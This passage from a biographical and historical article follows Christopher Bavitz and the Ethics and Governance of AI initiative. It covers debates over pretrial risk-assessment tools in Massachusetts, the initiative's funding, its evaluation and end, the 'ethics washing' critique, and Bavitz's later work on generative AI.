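The commission also recommended keeping cash bail until the recent reforms had time to work. WGBH's *State Commission Recommends Keeping Cash Bail in Massachusetts at Least for Now* (2020) reported that the share of defendants held on bail had fallen from 7.8% to 6.9% since Brangan. But according to the commission, the share held without bail rose from 3.0% to 3.7% over the same period, so total detention barely changed. Atara Rich-Shea, who ran the Bail Fund and sat on the commission, welcomed the decision on tools but said the hoped-for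 change of culture "did not happen in the courts".

### Stronger objections, and a defense

Some of Bavitz's co-signatories took a more radical position than the letters did. In *Interventions over Predictions*, Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2018) argued that the central ethical question about risk assessment concerns its purpose more than its bias or accuracy. The paper's five authors, who did not include Bavitz, had all signed both letters.

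Barabas, Dinakar and their co-authors argued that most tools use regression, a method that finds which facts tend to accompany an outcome without showing what causes it. Facts such as age and criminal history predict well, but a court cannot change them, so a judge can use the score only to decide whom to hold. Detention may then make later crime more likely, because people can lose their jobs and their families can be weakened, and any new crime would seem to confirm the prediction. They proposed using machine learning to find possible causes of crime, and then testing those causes in a causal model, so that officials could learn how to lower a person's risk.

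For example, a conventional tool might show that people who missed one court date are likely to miss another. A causal study would test whether a text message or a ride to the courthouse would get them there. The reminders in the Massachusetts law fit this causal approach well. The approach is harder to apply to an individual bail hearing, because the judge has to decide now, often without good evidence on what would help.

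In July 2019, 27 researchers from six universities went further and rejected pretrial tools as a way to reduce jail populations. *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns*, by Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle, summarizes the objections. Many tools define flight and danger too broadly. No available tool can adequately distinguish one person's risk of violence from another's, and a label such as "high risk" hides that uncertainty. Records of arrests, convictions and sentences also reflect unequal treatment of Black and Latino people compared with white people who behave the same way. The 27 researchers concluded that these problems "cannot be resolved with technical fixes", whereas the 2017 letter was largely a list of possible fixes.

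Bavitz probably did not sign the 2019 statement. The Berkman Klein Center named two of its directors, Martha Minow and Zittrain, among the signatories, but not Bavitz, who was also a faculty co-director. There is no good basis for attributing the statement's position to him.

Within days, Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin (2019) objected in *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'* that the critics had described the tools inaccurately. The most widely used one, the Public Safety Assessment, does not use arrest records, has a public scoring method, and separates the risk of flight from the risk to public safety. It ranks defendants by relative risk, which is easier than estimating the exact chance that one person will commit a crime in a short period. They also argued that judges already rely on criminal records, often in very quick hearings, and that rejecting the tools would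 not change those hearings.

Their corrections about the Public Safety Assessment are useful but answer only part of the objection. The tool counts convictions, which the critics also consider distorted, and Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin acknowledge that most validation studies use new arrests to measure success. If the police arrest one group more readily, such a study can make a biased prediction look accurate. The argument from the status quo is stronger, especially in places that jail many people who cannot afford bail. It is less persuasive in Massachusetts, where courts were already releasing about nine in ten defendants.

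### Bavitz's testimony in 2019

Bavitz continued to ask for study and public oversight. On October 1, 2019, he testified to a legislative committee in favor of two bills, H.2701 and S.1876, which would have created a state commission on the use of algorithms throughout government. In *MA Legislature Considers Proposals to Study Use of Algorithms in Government*, Bavitz (2019) called the proposals "an important — indeed, necessary — step" toward protecting people's rights to due process. Thirteen others from the Berkman Klein community joined his written submission. It is unclear what became of the bills after the hearing.

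The proposal covered much more than bail. The American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts testified that the state's juvenile probation system and its Disabled Persons Protection Commission already used risk assessment instruments without regulation, and that the people affected might not know about them. Under the bills, the new commission would study companies' claims to trade secrecy, and Bavitz warned that the same claims might stop it from getting the information it needed.

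## How the initiative ended and what it achieved

When Bavitz testified in October 2019, the initiative had made most of its grants. Etulain and colleagues count nine in 2017, 15 in 2018 and 14 in 2019, or 38 of the 41 it made in total. Work on the projects continued for longer, and 2019 was the busiest year, with 32 under way.

The Media Lab, which had annual grants for 2017 and 2018, sent the donors its final report on the second year in February 2020. Berkman Klein, which also had a grant for 2019, sent its final report in May 2020. A few smaller projects continued, including a 2021 online conference on disinformation. The last project, apparently the Oxford Internet Institute's research on the governance of new technologies, finished in 2022.

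Etulain and colleagues describe the initiative as a five-year program that was nearing "the end of its funding" in 2021, and there is no sign that anyone shut it down early. It is unclear whether the donors had fixed that length at the start, or whether they considered a renewal. The donors do not seem to have announced the end publicly. The initiative's website is out of date and still describes the work as current. In March 2026, the Berkman Klein Center also had an out-of-date page that described the work as current, and the page's most recent news was the 2019 challenge for journalism projects.

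### Ito's departure from MIT

Joichi Ito, the Media Lab's director, resigned from MIT on September 7, 2019, over money from Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender. Ito had acknowledged taking $525,000 from Epstein for the lab and $1.2 million for his own investment funds, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Director of MIT Media Lab resigns after outcry*. According to Physics World's *MIT Media Lab boss quits over Jeffrey Epstein links* (2019), the New Yorker then reported that Ito and the lab's former head of fundraising had worked to keep Epstein's contributions anonymous, although MIT's donor database listed Epstein as disqualified.

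The scandal affected others connected with the initiative. Ito also left the board of the Knight Foundation, one of the donors, and a visiting professorship at Harvard Law School. Physics World reported that Nathan Matias, whose CivilServant project had a grant from the fund, had cut ties with the Media Lab in late August.

Etulain and colleagues interviewed Ito in January 2022 but do not connect his resignation to the end of the initiative. They also do not explain why Berkman Klein received an annual grant for 2019 and the Media Lab did not. There is no good basis for attributing the initiative's end or the difference in funding to the scandal.

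### What the evaluators found

In August 2021 the Miami Foundation, which managed the donors' money, hired Caribou Digital to assess what the grants had achieved. Etulain and colleagues read more than 200 documents, including grantees' proposals and their reports to the donors. They sought 37 interviews and completed 30, of which 25 were with grantees, three with people from the anchor institutions and two with outside organizations. They also sent a survey to 37 grantees, but only eight replied.

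The initiative had never written a theory of change, which is an account of how a program's activities should lead to its intended results. The evaluators had little choice but to reconstruct one, which they used to organize their findings. Because it was written at the end, it contained no targets that the initiative could have missed. The evaluators advised future donors to agree on a theory and a few measures before making grants, and to review progress at least twice a year.

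The grantees produced over 250 publications and about 20 software tools. Some of the research was influential. In a random sample of 45 academic works, a third had at least 100 citations, although nearly a third had five or fewer. The evaluators found much less evidence that people used the software, and could not always tell whether a tool was still running.

Fourteen of the 39 grantees gave examples of informing governments or companies, such as by testifying or briefing officials. Ten linked their work to a change in policy or practice. Seven, which had received about $1.4 million in total, reported nothing beyond their publications and prototypes.

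Etulain and colleagues were more critical of how the initiative distributed its money and connected its grantees. Academic institutions received 80% of the funding, and only six grantees (15%) were outside the United States, although the founders had international ambitions. The evaluators suggested that future donors could cap the number of grants to any one type of organization.

The founders had also promised a "common roof" for people working on AI ethics. The anchor institutions ran some activities together, including a course and a fellowship program called Assembly, but the evaluators found no sustained collaboration between them. No one officially brought the funded projects together either. Some interviewees thought a community now existed and that Harvard and MIT had helped build it. The organizers of a conference on algorithmic fairness called the wider field "a morass" in a survey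 response.

### How far to trust the grantees' accounts

Most of the evidence of influence comes from the grantees. They had a reason to look successful in reports to their donors, and those with little to report may have been less likely to answer a survey. But self-reporting can also miss real effects. Gordon Pennycook, a psychologist whose misinformation research the fund supported, said that technology companies "hardly ever" tell researchers which advice they have used. Other grantees had signed non-disclosure agreements or did not want to endanger a relationship with a company.

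Such accounts are fairly reliable on what a grantee did, because testimony and court briefs usually leave a public record. They are much weaker on whether the same change would have happened anyway. The ten grantees' claims therefore vary a good deal in strength, as these examples show:

| Grantee | Reported change | Evidence of the grantee's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Internet Institute | Amazon added a test for bias to its cloud software | Amazon publicly credited the institute's research |
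| Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group | A New Jersey court ruled for a defendant in a dispute over software evidence | The group reports that the court cited its work |
| American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts | Several towns and cities banned government face surveillance | The grant paid for a policy lawyer who worked on the campaign |
| Mozilla Foundation | Pinterest and Twitter banned political advertising | Mozilla itself said that direct attribution was difficult |
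| Berkman Klein and the Media Lab | Massachusetts dropped its plan to require risk scores in bail decisions | Their own reports and Ito's recollection, with dates that partly count against them |

Amazon's statement is the best evidence here because it comes from the organization that made the change. The count of ten gives equal weight to cases like Amazon's and Mozilla's. It is a reasonable measure of how many grantees saw a connection between their work and a decision, but a poor estimate of how many decisions the initiative changed.

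### The charge that AI ethics served industry

While the initiative was running, critics began to argue that money from technology companies was distorting AI ethics. In April 2019 the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger accused companies of "ethics washing", or funding ethical debate to create an illusion of action and delay regulation. He wanted universities to take control of the debate from industry, according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019).

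That December, Rodrigo Ochigame applied a similar argument to the initiative by name. Ochigame had worked for 14 months as a graduate researcher in Ito's AI ethics group and left when Ito first apologized over Epstein. In *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, 2019), Ochigame wrote that governments can leave a technology to voluntary principles, require modest technical adjustments, or restrict and even ban it. Companies can accept principles and adjustments, but bans cost them sales. Research that treats the problem as "bias" or "fairness" in the software therefore suits them, because it suggests that adjusting the software is enough.

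Ochigame pointed to several links between the fund and the industry. Its first director, Tim Hwang, had led Google's public policy work on AI. Reid Hoffman, one of the two largest donors, sat on Microsoft's board. The fund also supported the conference on algorithmic fairness, alongside Google, Facebook and Microsoft. About three-quarters of the fund's money came from the technology fortunes of Hoffman and Pierre Omidyar. Omidyar also funded The Intercept, as the article discloses.

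The most detailed evidence concerns a different organization, the Partnership on AI, an industry-founded group that the Media Lab had joined. In November 2018 its staff drafted a statement on a California law that would end cash bail and expand the use of risk assessment tools. The draft listed minimum requirements for using the tools responsibly. Ochigame and three colleagues, whose research had led them to oppose the tools altogether, objected that the draft made a political problem look like a technical one. They urged Ito to leave the Partnership. He agreed in private that industry groups "water down stuff we try to say", but the lab stayed. Ito had already expressed some of these doubts publicly in the first Massachusetts letter by Barabas and colleagues.

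Ito did not respond to The Intercept's requests for comment, and it is unclear whether anyone at Harvard replied publicly. The initiative had presented itself as a counterweight to industry. Etulain and colleagues accept that description but do not measure whether the initiative had that effect. Some of the achievements they list could support either their view or Ochigame's. People from the anchor institutions dined with Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 to offer advice before he testified to Congress. Facebook translated Berkman Klein's teaching materials into more than 30 languages, and some researchers later took jobs at Google and Facebook. The evaluators treat such contacts as ways to influence companies, whereas Ochigame saw friendly criticism of executives as a way to start doing business with them.

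The fund's grants are the best answer to Ochigame's criticism. It gave the ACLU of Massachusetts $500,000 for a campaign against face surveillance, which helped win the kind of local ban that Ochigame says companies oppose. The evaluators' list of the initiative's work also includes the July 2019 statement in which 27 researchers rejected pretrial risk assessment. Ochigame describes no case of a donor blocking or altering a project. But donors can also shape a field by choosing whom to fund, and little of the money went to advocacy groups.

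The article does not mention Bavitz, but much of his work fits its description of moderate regulation. His team advised governments on how to test tools, write contracts and choose fairness criteria. However, the second Massachusetts letter opposed requiring the tools at all. Ochigame also acknowledges that none of the Partnership's major companies sold pretrial tools. These companies therefore had little to gain directly from the work on bail. They could have benefited only indirectly, if officials became used to answering objections with technical adjustments and then did the same with facial recognition, which the companies did sell.

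The criticism outlasted the initiative. Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues reprinted Ochigame's article in *Economies of Virtue*, a scholarly collection on AI ethics.

### What survived

Several projects found new homes or new money:

- The conference on algorithmic fairness grew from a small workshop into an annual event of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists. One of its organizers said it had helped make the subject respectable in technical fields that had not taken it seriously.
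- The Markup, a newsroom that investigates technology, used $750,000 from the fund to get started and had raised $25 million by the end of the grant.
- CivilServant, which studies online communities, became the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University.
- DigiChina, which translates and analyzes Chinese technology policy, moved from a think tank to Stanford University with several years of funding from the Ford Foundation.

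Teaching was less durable. The evaluators found that in 2022 the anchor institutions no longer seemed to offer the AI courses they had created, although other universities had started many of their own.

Berkman Klein continued to work on AI after the grants ended and still calls this work "Ethics and Governance of AI", which can give the impression that the initiative never stopped. In 2025 it appointed a new executive director, Alex Pascal, and a chief AI scientist, Josh Joseph, who began building an in-house research group, according to the Berkman Klein Center. That April, Finale Doshi-Velez and Mason Kortz, who led the 2017 paper on explanation, gave a talk there on designing AI to support decisions that involve value judgments.

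Much of the center's newer work is about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight. Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at the law school, told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that the law could classify agents as it does animals, by how domesticated or dangerous they are, to decide who should be responsible for the harm they cause. A shopping assistant might be a Pomeranian, and a system that acts unpredictably on its own might be a wolf. The center released this framework in November 2026, four months after it announced a research program on AI and the safety of young people (Berkman Klein Center, *Ethics and Governance of AI*).

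The status of the algorithms and justice work is less clear. The Berkman Klein Center's profile of Bavitz marks the AGTech Forum as a past project, but not Algorithms and Justice. The center also applies that label to the work on international policy, in *AI: Global Governance and Inclusion*. The missing label is weak evidence that the justice work continues. In January 2026 the center still described the database of risk assessment tools as under development, years after students had used it, so nobody seems to have updated that page for a long time. Bavitz's 2019 testimony is the newest item in his profile specifically about government algorithms. The project has probably been inactive for years, although the center never formally closed it.

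### Bavitz after the initiative

In June 2021 Bavitz became Harvard Law School's vice dean for experiential and clinical education, responsible for supporting 36 clinics and 11 student practice organizations. In July 2026 he still held that post, ran the Cyberlaw Clinic and was a faculty co-director of Berkman Klein, according to the Cyberlaw Clinic's *Christopher T. Bavitz*.

The clinic has continued to take on AI matters. In 2024 it helped Doshi-Velez and another Harvard computer scientist, Elena Glassman, submit comments on AI to the federal standards agency. It also helped a public interest group argue to the US patent office that human inventorship remains important. Bavitz's personal part in these projects is unclear.

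His own public comments turned to generative AI, which raises questions closer to his original field of music and copyright. In April 2024 he tried to use a chatbot to write his "Last Lecture", one of four given to the graduating law class. Harvard Law Today's *With an AI assist, Bavitz urges students to look beyond the binary* (2024) describes the results. A general request produced platitudes about work-life balance, and a more specific one was not much better. When he supplied the texts of earlier lectures, the chatbot identified their themes but lost their "heart and soul". Bavitz conceded that a human asked to summarize them might have done the same.

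He told the students that the issue was "what better means", rather than whether people or machines do things better. His team had seen the same problem when government offices bought risk assessment tools without first deciding what would count as success. His examples in the lecture came from music. Discussing a viral song that imitated the voices of Drake and The Weeknd, he worried that arguments over "real vs. fake" were too simple, because producers had been transforming other artists' recordings long before AI. He expected AI to change legal research much as the databases Lexis and Westlaw had, and lawyers to face similar questions about combining human and machine work.
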